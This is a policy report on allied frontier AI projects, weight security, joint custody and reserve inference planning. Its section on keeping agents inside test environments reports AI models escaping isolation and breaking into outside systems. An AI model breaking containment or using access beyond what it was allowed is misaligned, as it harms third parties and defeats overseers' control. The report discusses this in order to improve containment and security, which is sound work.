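The most quoted argument for a joint project is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries outside the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues got the figure in October 2025 from the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who label their work "machine learning". They counted anyone who works outside the two countries or came from elsewhere, including someone who left Toronto or Tehran twenty years ago and now works at Google.

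So the figure shows where talent came from but is little help in predicting who would move. It also includes people from countries that would never be members. Lifetime citations favour senior academics, whereas a frontier project mostly needs engineers who have trained a very large model in the past year or two, and they may have published nothing about it.

Leicht argues that hiring from American developers is a legal way to learn the methods they keep secret. Leicht would guarantee each founder hundreds of millions of dollars and pay some 3,000 technical staff in cash what American companies pay in shares. Learning methods this way may be getting harder, because developers now share less information internally and depend more on AI agents.

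A new developer without a frontier model has to rent coding agents from the companies it hopes to replace, and Leicht says Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building competitors. The project could therefore be barred from spending its $3 billion for foreign agents. It could use open-weight agents instead, but they would slow its effort to catch up.

Data is a smaller obstacle. Most of the text that models learn from is public. The main expense is paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check examples, which ten countries can share. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes work by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Hospitals in several countries could use this method to improve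 a letter-drafting model without sending patient notes abroad, but it wouldn't make up for a shortage of chips.

### Votes, contracts and the right to leave

Suppose five countries put up $40 billion for one site and its staff. Germany pays 30%, France 25%, Canada 20%, Australia 15% and the Netherlands 10%. These shares are invented, but any real project would have to choose among rules like the following.

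| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five | Any country |
| One country, one vote | Any three | Any three |
| Votes in proportion to money, simple majority | Germany and France together | No country alone |
| Votes in proportion to money, two-thirds majority | Any four, or Germany and France with Canada or Australia | Eight of the ten possible pairs |

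CERN gives each member one vote and sets contributions by national income. In the example, that would let Canada, Australia and the Netherlands outvote the two countries that pay 55% of the bill. This works for CERN because its members rarely have much to lose from a physics experiment. But a frontier model has military uses, and the German finance ministry is unlikely to let three smaller payers decide who gets it. CERN's costs also rise in steps, since members decide on each new accelerator separately, and Belfield would copy that feature.

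Slow decisions would be expensive. If two-thirds of the $40 billion went on servers and networking, a month's argument over whether to start a training run would waste about $540 million in capital costs. Governments should vote on the budget, membership and safety limits, and leave everything else to the managers. Leicht proposes adding a senior official in each capital whose only job is to deal with the project. Tan and colleagues would begin with four laboratories rather than twenty, which would probably speed up decisions more than any voting rule.

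Dividing contracts among the members is harder. Governments usually want their own companies to receive work in proportion to what each government contributes. Airbus, which European governments set up in 1970, could offer this because the members made most of the aircraft, with wings built in Britain, fuselages in Germany, tails in Spain, and final assembly in France. In the AI example, about $27 billion would go on servers built around American chips, leaving $13 billion to share out. Germany would pay $12 billion and get back about $4 billion in contracts, even if all the remaining money went to members' companies. Most building work would go to the host country, which would make the split even more uneven.

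Tan and colleagues recommend against permanent national quotas, and blame political interference for the troubles of Gaia-X, a European cloud project. They are right about efficiency, but their advice may be of little use to a minister who has to defend a $12 billion commitment at home.

#### Custody and exit

If France hosted the only copy of the weights, the other four would depend on France as they now depend on the United States. France would be a more predictable partner for most of them, but the hospital agency in Australia would still lose its model if a French government ordered the site to stop serving it. Giving every member a copy removes that risk but adds four more places from which someone could steal the weights. Belfield's compromise is to send the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, under monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. The partners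 would have to agree in advance that no one could use the monitoring to cut off a member's access to the model.

Belfield models the US-led partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, whose history is a warning on this point. Allies joined in three tiers, with larger contributors getting more technology and earlier access, and the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkish factories were making parts for the aircraft. The United States also kept Turkey's first jets, which Turkey had already paid towards.

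Members may also want to leave. Suppose Canada has paid half of its $8 billion contribution when the United States offers it a permanent exemption from export controls on models if it quits the project. Leicht would make members who leave forfeit their shares. That works if the shares look valuable, but if training is going badly they look worthless, and Canada saves $4 billion by leaving. The penalty is therefore weakest when members are most tempted to leave. Collecting all the money at the start would work better because leaving would then save nothing, but few parliaments would agree to it.

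### American pressure through chips

The three designs other than Belfield's depend on chips whose sale the US government can block. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Leicht expects Washington to reconsider selling the chips once the project shows signs of success.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States blocks chip exports, the coalition withholds chipmaking machines and raw materials from the American supply chain, and memory too if South Korea joins. Nvidia would suffer quickly, so it has a reason to lobby to keep exports going. Washington might also prefer to tolerate a project it expects to fail. This is plausible, but as Leicht admits, the shield uses up bargaining power that the members could otherwise put toward guaranteed access to American models.

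The burden would also fall unevenly. The most important machines come from ASML, so the Netherlands would bear most of the loss, though it holds only 10% of the votes in the five-country example. Under a majority rule, the other members could vote for a Dutch export ban that they would barely feel. The Dutch government would surely demand a veto, and American officials would then need to persuade only the Netherlands to block the ban. The coalition could fix some of this with a fund to compensate ASML, but Leicht's budget doesn't include one.

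Members also depend on the United States for defence, so Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Belfield, writing two years earlier, called a project without the Americans a poor second best. Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lack much of the testing skill and nearly all of the memory production it would want. Leicht's core of the EU, Canada and Australia is easier to assemble, but it would have less to withhold in a dispute.

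### Carnegie's alternative of pooling supply chains

Winter-Levy and co-authors propose a loose network of democracies, led by the United States, that would have no model of its own. Each member would contribute what it has: Canadian hydropower, Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, Australian minerals, and Norwegian savings. The members wouldn't need to agree on every question of AI policy or create a formal institution.

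The practical proposals are modest. Members would fast-track national security reviews of allied investment in data centres, recognise one another's safety tests, and use joint investment and purchase guarantees to reduce Chinese control of minerals. They might also agree on how to tax AI, so that they don't undercut one another. The most ambitious proposal is to revive the Biden administration's tiers for chip exports, but negotiate them with allies, so that members get preferential treatment in return for adopting common security standards.

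This would cost little beside a joint model, and each part could go ahead without the rest. It would help a country that needs chips, investment or a grid connection, but it offers much less to one that fears an order from Washington. A negotiated chip tier might have stopped the sudden rule changes of recent years, but the June order concerned models. The paper suggests that a group hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could gain some leverage by threatening to take it offline. For most allied data centres, that would mean seizing control from American owners, a much bigger step than approving data centres faster.

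The coalition also benefits the United States more than its partners, because it spreads the burden of construction and keeps allies inside the American technology system. That makes it the easiest of these proposals to negotiate. An ally could join it and still store open-weight models at home.

### Arriving late, and whether it matters

The commercial case against a joint model is strong. Customers have little reason to pay for the second-best general model when the best costs about the same. Tan and colleagues report that in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had under 4% even in France. Leicht notes that xAI, which has one of the largest clusters in the world, now rents compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Airbus did eventually catch Boeing, but it didn't deliver more airliners in a year until 2003, and an airliner sells for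 decades, while a frontier model leads for perhaps three months.

Leicht replies, much as Abecassis and colleagues do, that governments pay for fighter aircraft and satellites without expecting a profit, and that a frontier model may be an asset of that kind. Member governments would be the first customers. The public would own shares that might become valuable, and the developer could put reliability ahead of growth because it would have no impatient investors. If frontier AI determines the outcome of wars and how economies fare, $125 billion a year is affordable, since it is about half of one percent of the combined income of the EU, Canada and Australia.

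This answers the objection about profit but not the one about lateness. A fighter that arrives two generations late is a bad fighter, whoever paid for it. Leicht accepts this and concludes that a project that can't reach the frontier isn't worth starting. Leicht's reasons are much the same as those Merchant gives against Australia's AI factories. Abecassis and colleagues disagree, arguing that a failed attempt would still leave trained people, datasets and data centres.

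Neither position covers a short cut-off like the one in June, when a stored open-weight model would have been enough for hospitals and ministries. The European Future AI Lab could train such a model, without Chinese origins, within its first budget. What remained of a failed frontier project would also be useful, but governments can buy most of it separately for a small fraction of $500 billion.

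A full frontier project makes sense only for governments that expect to be shut out of US models for a long time and think the newest models will be decisive. They would have to commit the money years before they knew whether they were right. Waiting for proof would be cheaper, but a US government that had permanently cut off access to its models would probably also stop selling the chips needed to replace them.

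## Protecting and testing models that allies share

If five allies each hold a copy of a frontier model, no single government can take it away from the other four, but a thief could steal it from any of the five. Adding users also increases the risk, because any new user could misuse the model or pass on a password. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

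This trade-off exists only while the weights are secret. As the American research institute RAND (2024) points out, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The hospital agency's stored open-weight model therefore needs protection only against tampering and leaks of patient notes. A closed model installed abroad, or one that allies had built together, would need much more protection.

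### Security levels for model weights

RAND's study defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker that a site should usually be able to stop. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what a site must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Update software, require a second proof of identity at login |
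| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights on servers only, guard the building, hire outside testers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Cut the number of people with access, require several people to approve sensitive actions |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave, keep weights encrypted even in use, have four independent layers of defence |
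| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely, supervise everyone who enters, have eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the only link out of a site carries 100 kilobytes a second. That is about 25,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 500 people reading answers as they appear. A thief using the whole link would need 116 days to send out a terabyte of weights, and someone should notice long before then. But a site serving 500,000 people at once would need a link a thousand times faster, and the same theft would take under three hours.

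The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both views could be right, depending on how many people a site serves. The experts also disagreed strongly about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgments, and nobody has publicly tested them against a real top-priority operation.

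The leading developers are around level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, says neither fully meets it. Security has probably still improved since 2024, when Belfield wrote that no company met level 3.

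An American negotiator might refuse to install a model's weights in Oslo, arguing that Norway couldn't protect them from Chinese intelligence. That argument is weaker than it sounds as long as the developers can't protect them either. It would become much stronger if the developers reached level 4 and the Norwegian site did not.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet attainable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that purpose-built sites could reach it with proven technology if they only run finished models. Such a site would have fixed software, very few visitors and links that carry data in only one direction. Those limits would be awkward for a busy public service, and RAND recommends the design mainly for national security and emergency response. It proposes detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so an ally could not order such a site today.

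Training at security level 5 is harder. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a preliminary standard for resisting an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. They would keep each group of machines that can read the weights inside one building, and use encrypted disks to send out any data too large for the group's narrow outgoing link. They accept that this may rule out training one model across distant sites. European governments hoping to combine several gigafactories for one training run might therefore have to choose between that plan and protection against the strongest attackers.

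Allies could write a required level of security into any agreement to share weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes a standard that would become stricter in phases and that governments could use in procurement and export rules. Official work has started with *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft from the American standards agency NIST, but it offers only basic recommendations.

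### How the risk grows with each site

If every site has the same chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, and break-ins at different sites are independent, then for *n* sites:

chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses an invented *p* of 2%.

| Sites | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% |
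| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

Real sites would differ in security, and the weakest would add the most risk. If four sites each had a 1% chance of theft per year and a fifth had a 10% chance, the group's annual risk would be 13.5%. Closing one of the strong sites would reduce this to 12.7%, while raising the weak site to the others' standard would reduce it to 4.9%. Allies should therefore spend their security budget on the weakest member before they consider excluding any other.

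The formula also assumes that the sites have nothing in common, although they would probably run much of the same software and share some staff. Suppose all five sites in the table use the same management program, and attackers have an extra 3% chance each year of finding a flaw in it that opens every site. The chance of theft then rises slightly, from 9.6% to 12.3%.

The shared flaw weakens the backup much more. An attacker who wants to deny the model to the allies has to disable all five sites. If each site independently had a 2% chance of being disabled in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year would be about three in a billion. The shared flaw raises it to 3%. An administrator with passwords for every site creates the same problem.

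Shared software can also make the formula overstate the risk of theft. If a flaw in that software were the only way into any site, and had a 2% chance of appearing each year, five sites would be no more likely than one to lose the weights, but the extra sites would provide no backup against that attack.

Thiergart and colleagues deal with part of this by requiring encryption devices from two different suppliers on the links between sites, so that one flaw doesn't expose the traffic. Allies could do the same with management software and bar any one person from running every site. This would cost more and need more engineers, who are already scarce.

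### Three ways to share a model

An ally can use a model over a network, hold the weights in its own secure facility, or share custody so that no party can run the model alone.

| | Access over a network | Weights in the ally's facility | Joint custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ally could learn | The model's answers, which can help train a copy | The weights too, if it breaks its promises | The weights only if enough parties cooperate or the hardware fails |
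| What others learn about the ally | Its questions, unless the provider keeps no record | Little, if records stay on site | Depends on who runs the machines |
| Who can end it | The developer or its government, at once | The host, or anyone who controls the operator | Enough key-holders to block a restart |

Network access protects the weights best, but it still lets users copy some of the model's ability from its outputs. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI write that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. An allied ministry could become one of those intermediaries if its staff resold their accounts. The provider would also learn from an allied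 cyber agency's questions which systems that agency was worried about.

Installing the weights in the ally's facility makes the developer depend on the host instead of the other way around. The developer can stop sending new versions, but the host can keep running the old one unless the software needs regular permission from the developer or the operator has to obey American orders. The developer must also trust the host government, which could send in the police to seize the weights. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to secure weights where the local intelligence service is willing to use state power at home.

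Joint custody is meant to avoid relying on either side. In the simplest form, the weights would be encrypted and the key split into five shares, one for each country, with any three enough to rebuild it. To start the model, officials from three countries would each supply a share to the chips, which would decrypt the weights internally. Requiring more shares would make the weights harder to steal but would also make it easier for members to deny the others access to the model.

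| Shares needed to start the model | Holders a thief must compromise | Holders needed to block a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each holder had an independent 2% chance of losing its share in a year, a thief would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of collecting three. Requiring all five would be safer, but it would give every member, including the United States if it took part, the power to cut off the rest. Requiring three of five looks like a sensible compromise for a model that the members built together. An American developer would be unlikely to accept it, because three foreign governments could run its model over its objections.

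Joint custody is weakest while the model is running, because the machine must then hold the weights in usable form. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and that chipmakers' security promises exclude physical attacks. The country that hosts the machines has physical access to them, so it might be able to extract the weights without the other countries' shares. Until the hardware improves, joint custody would need on-site inspectors as well as cryptography. Companies can already require two people to approve critical operations on a model, but no group of governments appears to have tried the equivalent.

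### Keeping AI agents inside the test environment

A secure site must also stop a model from entering systems without permission. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, when OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. Anthropic has also disclosed that AI agents left a test environment and broke into outside systems, and Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company.

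Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that described OpenAI's models as having gone rogue, because this shifts the blame away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They are right about responsibility, but the models also took a route that nobody had chosen for them, so a site can't rely on written instructions to keep an agent contained.

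Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. Every allied site running a shared model therefore needs its own isolation and someone on duty with the authority to stop a test. Some defences against theft would also help with containment, since a limited outgoing connection restricts an AI agent as well as a spy. Thiergart and colleagues class a misbehaving model as an insider threat, though their draft has no measures specifically for it.

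Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

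According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act's research exemption places such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the exemption might also cover a joint European project while it tests an unreleased model. Its members would then have to agree on their own containment rules, and on who pays if an agent from a shared site damages a company in another country.

### What testing institutes do together

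Governments can test a model together without giving one another its weights. British and American institutes did so with Kimi K3 in July, and several wider arrangements now exist.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have agreed | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada partnership, renewed October 2026 | The two governments and their AI institutes | Share findings, test methods and warnings | Nothing in the announcement |
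| International network of institutes | Originally ten countries and the EU | Make test methods and results comparable | Nothing, since members take part voluntarily |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Develop a common framework for testing and managing risk | Nothing, since it is a diplomatic statement |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Not an agreement between institutes | Legal duties, with fines |

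The British and Canadian governments plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports can go through Five Eyes channels. The two countries will also work on compatible security standards, which could eventually save a Canadian agency from repeating a British test. Staff exchanges and coordinated tests would probably do the most to build shared capability, but the governments have promised only to explore them.

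The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on inconsistent test results. Two institutes can get very different results from the same model if one allows it more attempts or switches off its safeguards. A small country that can't afford its own tests needs to know how a test was run before it relies on someone else's score.

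President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France and Japan among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. An earlier list, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had only six states, without Britain or Japan. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also promise to share warnings of serious incidents, but commit only to exploring whether a new mechanism for doing so would help.

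*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. Developers promise to support independent testing only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic could sign this promise and still exclude Britain's AI Security Institute from its next pre-release test, as it reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 in September.

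One of the developers' firmer commitments is to have mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms are a sensible precaution against a dangerous model, but they would also let a developer carry out an order to cut off an ally. An ally that held the weights itself could not be cut off this way, but it would have to take over the duty to shut the model down when necessary.

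### Whether an allied project would be safer

Some people worry that an allied frontier project would speed up a race in which developers already have too little time for safety. Weak security makes this worse. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that an American lead is useless if a rival can steal the model, because the theft would take away the time a careful developer could have spent on safety. Harjas cites a cybersecurity start-up that broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. The essay is about American companies, but a new project with no experience defending its weights would be at least as exposed.

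This objection is weak against most of what allies could do together, because running existing models and sharing test results add no competitor. A full frontier project would add one, but the compute that allies could pool by the end of 2027 is too small a fraction of the leaders' to put much direct pressure on them. Washington and Beijing might still react to the project's ambitions by pushing their own developers to move faster.

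Another worry is concentration of power. A few governments that jointly controlled the best model for hacking or surveillance could use it against other countries or their own citizens, and military secrecy would make this hard to detect. But power over frontier models is already concentrated in companies and governments over which voters have little say. The companies choose who may use the models, and governments, as RUSI observes, are trying to regain some control.

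Belfield argues that an allied public-private project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state. Training would take place at heavily secured sites, and several governments would share responsibility for it. Belfield also proposes that regulators assess the risks of each large training run in advance, and perhaps eventually approve it, as they do with rocket launches.

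These advantages are plausible, but the remedy for racing makes the concentration of power worse. In Belfield's plan, the project eventually absorbs the remaining frontier projects, which would reduce the number of competitors but leave one organisation in control of nearly all frontier development among the allies. If the project stayed small, it would concentrate little power but also do little to slow anyone down.

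Public ownership wouldn't by itself make the project careful either. According to Mehta, Rosen says that isolating systems and restricting employees' access would improve security but could slow development. A project willing to stay a year behind the frontier could accept that delay, but one that had to reach the frontier to justify its cost would face much the same pressure as a private developer, with parliaments asking why their money had produced nothing.

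Members could resist some of that pressure by deciding before training begins which test results would make them stop, and by assigning the tests to an institute that doesn't report to the project's managers. The Paris declaration contains no such thresholds, so members would have to write their own.

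## A worked plan for a mid-sized ally

A country that joins an allied project must still keep its hospitals and ministries running in the meantime, and it can buy most of the protection they need on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a six-layer strategy: access guarantees between governments, inference under national control, open-weight models in reserve, capability pooled with other countries, skilled people, and basic cyber security.

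The plan's estimates are tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for national inference, under $10 million for each adapted model, and tens of millions a year for testing and skills. The plan gives no figure for access guarantees, pooling or basic security. Each organisation would use two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. For an American ally, that would mean one American supplier and one Chinese. Many governments would refuse to use a Chinese supplier, so both closed suppliers would probably be American and subject to the same US government orders.

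A week before the June order, the US president gave national-security agencies similar advice in a memorandum, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### Where the published strategies disagree

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, recommend a similar mix but think governments often overstate their need for domestic compute. They would build enough for services such as health care and border management, and they worry more about countries that fail to use AI at all. For access, they want multi-year contracts with developers that include fixed allocations of compute and clauses against interruption.

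They published five months before the June order, which would have overridden any such clause. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski instead proposed asking Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies, though those promises could fail too.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) disagrees with both about scale. It attributes much of Europe's weakness to fragmented national efforts, and proposes that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool training runs, compute and stocks of chips while each country controls its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, grids and hospitals, where American platforms are less entrenched. This would cost several hundred billion dollars, so a country with $1 billion could pay for at most a third of one per cent of it.

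Brookings' other main proposal, to use public purchasing, needs little new money. EU public authorities spend about 13.6% of GDP on goods and services. At that rate, a country with a GDP of $1.2 trillion would spend $163 billion a year, about 650 times as much as a plan costing $250 million a year. Song and colleagues would use procurement to require providers to let customers move their data and models elsewhere. This requirement would probably do more for resilience than any single data centre.

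How much to spend on each layer also depends on how fast the frontier advances and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this lead the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium is large, Washington has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models, and an ally's best protection may be having something the American supply chain needs. The country in this example has no such asset, so its plan has to work without bargaining power.

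### Sizing the reserve service

This plan is for an imaginary ally with 30 million people and US$1 billion to spend over four years. The ally wants a reserve service that can run an open-weight model for essential public services if the closed models become unavailable.

The service's size depends on how much text one chip can produce. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference server, measured 2,816 output tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's GB300, running a DeepSeek model slightly smaller than GLM-5.2. Each request had 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is close to drafting a 750-word discharge letter from about 1,500 words of notes.

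No public service can keep its chips that busy. Suppose demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, and the operator plans to reach only 60% of the benchmark speed even then, because real requests vary and users dislike waiting. The chips then average 20% of the benchmark speed.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Essential users | 400,000 | Guess, 1.3% of the population |
| Output per user | 40,000 tokens a day | Guess, equal to 40 letters |
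| Output per chip | 2,816 tokens a second | Measured by vLLM |
| Average use | 20% | Guess, explained above |
| Sites | Two, each able to carry the whole load | Policy choice |
| Installed cost per chip | $120,000 | Earlier GB200 price, plus a premium for a newer chip and a small order |
| Power per chip, with cooling | 2.5 kilowatts | Earlier figures for GB200 |
| Electricity | 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | Guess |
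| Staff | 40 people at $150,000 a year | Guess, enough for cover at all hours |

The number of chips at each site is:

chips = daily output needed ÷ (output per chip per second × 86,400 × average use)

16 billion ÷ (2,816 × 86,400 × 0.2) ≈ 329

These chips come in racks of 72, so each site needs five racks, or 360 chips, which leaves 31 spares. The two sites together have 720 chips. They cost $86 million, draw 1.8 megawatts and use about $2.4 million of electricity a year. With four years of power and staff, the total is $120 million. Another $30 million to connect hospital and ministry software brings it to $150 million, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range. Each site draws less than a megawatt, so it could rent space in an existing data centre with liquid cooling instead of waiting for a new grid connection.

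If demand were ten times higher, the same design would need 7,200 chips and 18 megawatts, and would cost just over $1 billion. Demand could easily grow that much if staff started using agents, which reread files, check their work and try again. The government could then give up the second full site, choose a smaller model, or decide in advance which users lose service first.

Even if the ally knows its demand, its estimate of how many chips it needs could be several times too high or too low. *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in tests a GB200 handled 6,234 tokens a second when each user received 30 a second, but only 1,247 when each received 150. Software matters almost as much. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* reports that better serving software roughly tripled the output of the same 24 chips, so hiring a few good engineers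 could add as much capacity as buying several racks.

### Spending the billion

| Spending | US$ million over four years | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve service at two sites | 150 | National inference |
| Research computer with 2,000 chips, and a clause giving essential services priority in an emergency | 280 | National inference, skills |
| Security staff, and domestic copies of essential records | 250 | Basic cyber security |
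| Testing institute and training | 100 | Skills |
| Share of an open-weight model built with other allies | 100 | Pooled capability, open weights |
| Second suppliers and negotiators | 40 | Access guarantees |
| Adapting open models to the national language and services | 20 | Open weights |
| Held back for changes in chip prices | 60 | None |

The research computer is the most debatable item. With it, the government would have 2,720 chips in an emergency, enough for about eight times the assumed demand. It could rent the other 570 or so chips needed for the tenfold case if a domestic company had them available. Renting them for 18 days would cost about $640,000 at SemiAnalysis' retail price of $2.60 an hour, or $2.5 million at the $10 an hour in Carnegie's model. Scientists would use the computer the rest of the time but would lose access when an emergency began. Song and colleagues would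 probably cut the computer first, and a government that doubted the tenfold case could reasonably spend the money on security instead.

The security budget would pay 500 people $100,000 a year for four years and leave $50 million for the copies of records. Security is the item most likely to prevent harm in an ordinary year, when nobody withdraws anything.

The plan does not include building a frontier model, so the cyber agency would have no independent source of the best tools. It also leaves out private companies. If 15 million workers each used as much AI as the essential staff do, a reserve for all of them would need 27,000 chips, costing over $3 billion. These figures support Merchant's judgment that running all of Australia's inference on domestically owned compute would be inefficient and probably infeasible.

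### Four disruptions

The table tests the plan against an 18-day loss like the one in June, a lasting rule that allies receive new models six months late, a halt to chip sales, and an order that stops a foreign cloud company from serving the country.

| Measure | 18-day loss | Six months late | No new chips | Cloud stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second closed supplier | Covers most work, unless the order includes it | No help if the rule covers every developer | Unaffected | Helps if staff can reach it another way |
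| Reserve service | Covers essential users | Little help | Keeps running | Works only with copied records |
| Research computer | Absorbs extra demand | Little help | Adds capacity | Absorbs extra demand |
| Access agreement | Might prevent it | The main remedy | Might prevent it | Might prevent it |
| Security staff | Limit the damage from attacks | Limit the damage from attacks | Unaffected | Help to restore systems |
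| Still uncovered | The cyber agency's best tools, most companies | Cyber defence, research-heavy industries | Growing demand, newer models | Most business and government systems |

The plan handles the 18-day loss well. The reserve would matter only if the US government withdrew every American model. Hospitals would then work for 18 days with a model some months behind the best, and companies would have to make their own arrangements.

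It does little about the six-month delay, because a closed model that reached the reserve six months late would be about as good as the best open one, which everyone could already get. If cyber ability doubles every four months, as AISI found, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months. Leicht thinks there is a decent chance that some uses will require the very best AI, and drug discovery and finding software flaws are likely candidates. A delay could also happen without a government order. Merchant warns that developers short of chips may release their most demanding models in larger markets first.

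If the supply of new chips stopped, the reserve would shrink slowly. At the failure rate guessed earlier for Isambard-AI, about 550 of the reserve's 720 chips would still work after four years, more than the 329 it needs. Growing demand is a bigger problem. If demand doubled every year, the reserve would run short after about a year, or in under three years if it could also use the research computer.

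Newer models might also run badly on old chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives about 70 tokens a second for the older H200 and up to 11,814 for the GB300. Immature software probably explains part of that gap, since vLLM reports only a 10- to 20-fold difference between the two generations on DeepSeek models. Spare chips would be more useful in the research computer than in the strategic stocks Brookings suggests, because the performance a dollar buys rises 49% a year. A chip stored for two years would do less than half the work of a new one bought for the same money.

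The cloud order is the most damaging of the four. If the hospital agency keeps its patient records and staff logins with an American hyperscaler, the reserve model would start normally on Friday night, but doctors couldn't log in and the model would have no patient records to read. The plan therefore pays for domestic copies of essential records, and it should also include a separate login system. The sites need a domestic operator too. Even so, $50 million can't duplicate everything a government keeps in foreign clouds. Tax, payroll and most private companies would stop until they found another provider, which could take months.

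### Testing the fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests of the switch to an open-weight model but don't describe one. A useful test would involve real services and last long enough for the novelty to wear off.

The hospital agency could start with a test in one region that writes 100 discharge letters a day. For two weeks before the test, it records how long each letter takes, how many mistakes doctors correct, and how many tokens staff use. Managers know the month of the test but not the day. At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, as in June, network engineers block the closed model for 18 days. They measure how long the region takes to produce its first usable letter and to return to its normal rate. They also measure the queue at nine on Monday morning, when the reserve is most likely to be short of chips.

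To measure the loss of quality, the agency also runs the closed model on the same notes, without showing doctors its drafts. Reviewers compare the letters without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose 2% of the closed model's drafts contain a serious mistake, against 4% of the reserve's. Reviewers would need roughly 1,140 letters from each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and 18 days would produce 1,800. Doctors still check and sign every letter, and the medical director can end the test at any time.

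The other disruptions need different tests. Engineers can check the tenfold case at night by replaying a day's recorded requests ten times over. They can test the cloud order by blocking the foreign logins and records as well as the model, first in a training ward and later in a real one. The cyber agency can estimate the effect of a six-month delay by having one team search a piece of software for flaws with the newest model and another search it with a six-month-old one, then comparing what they find.

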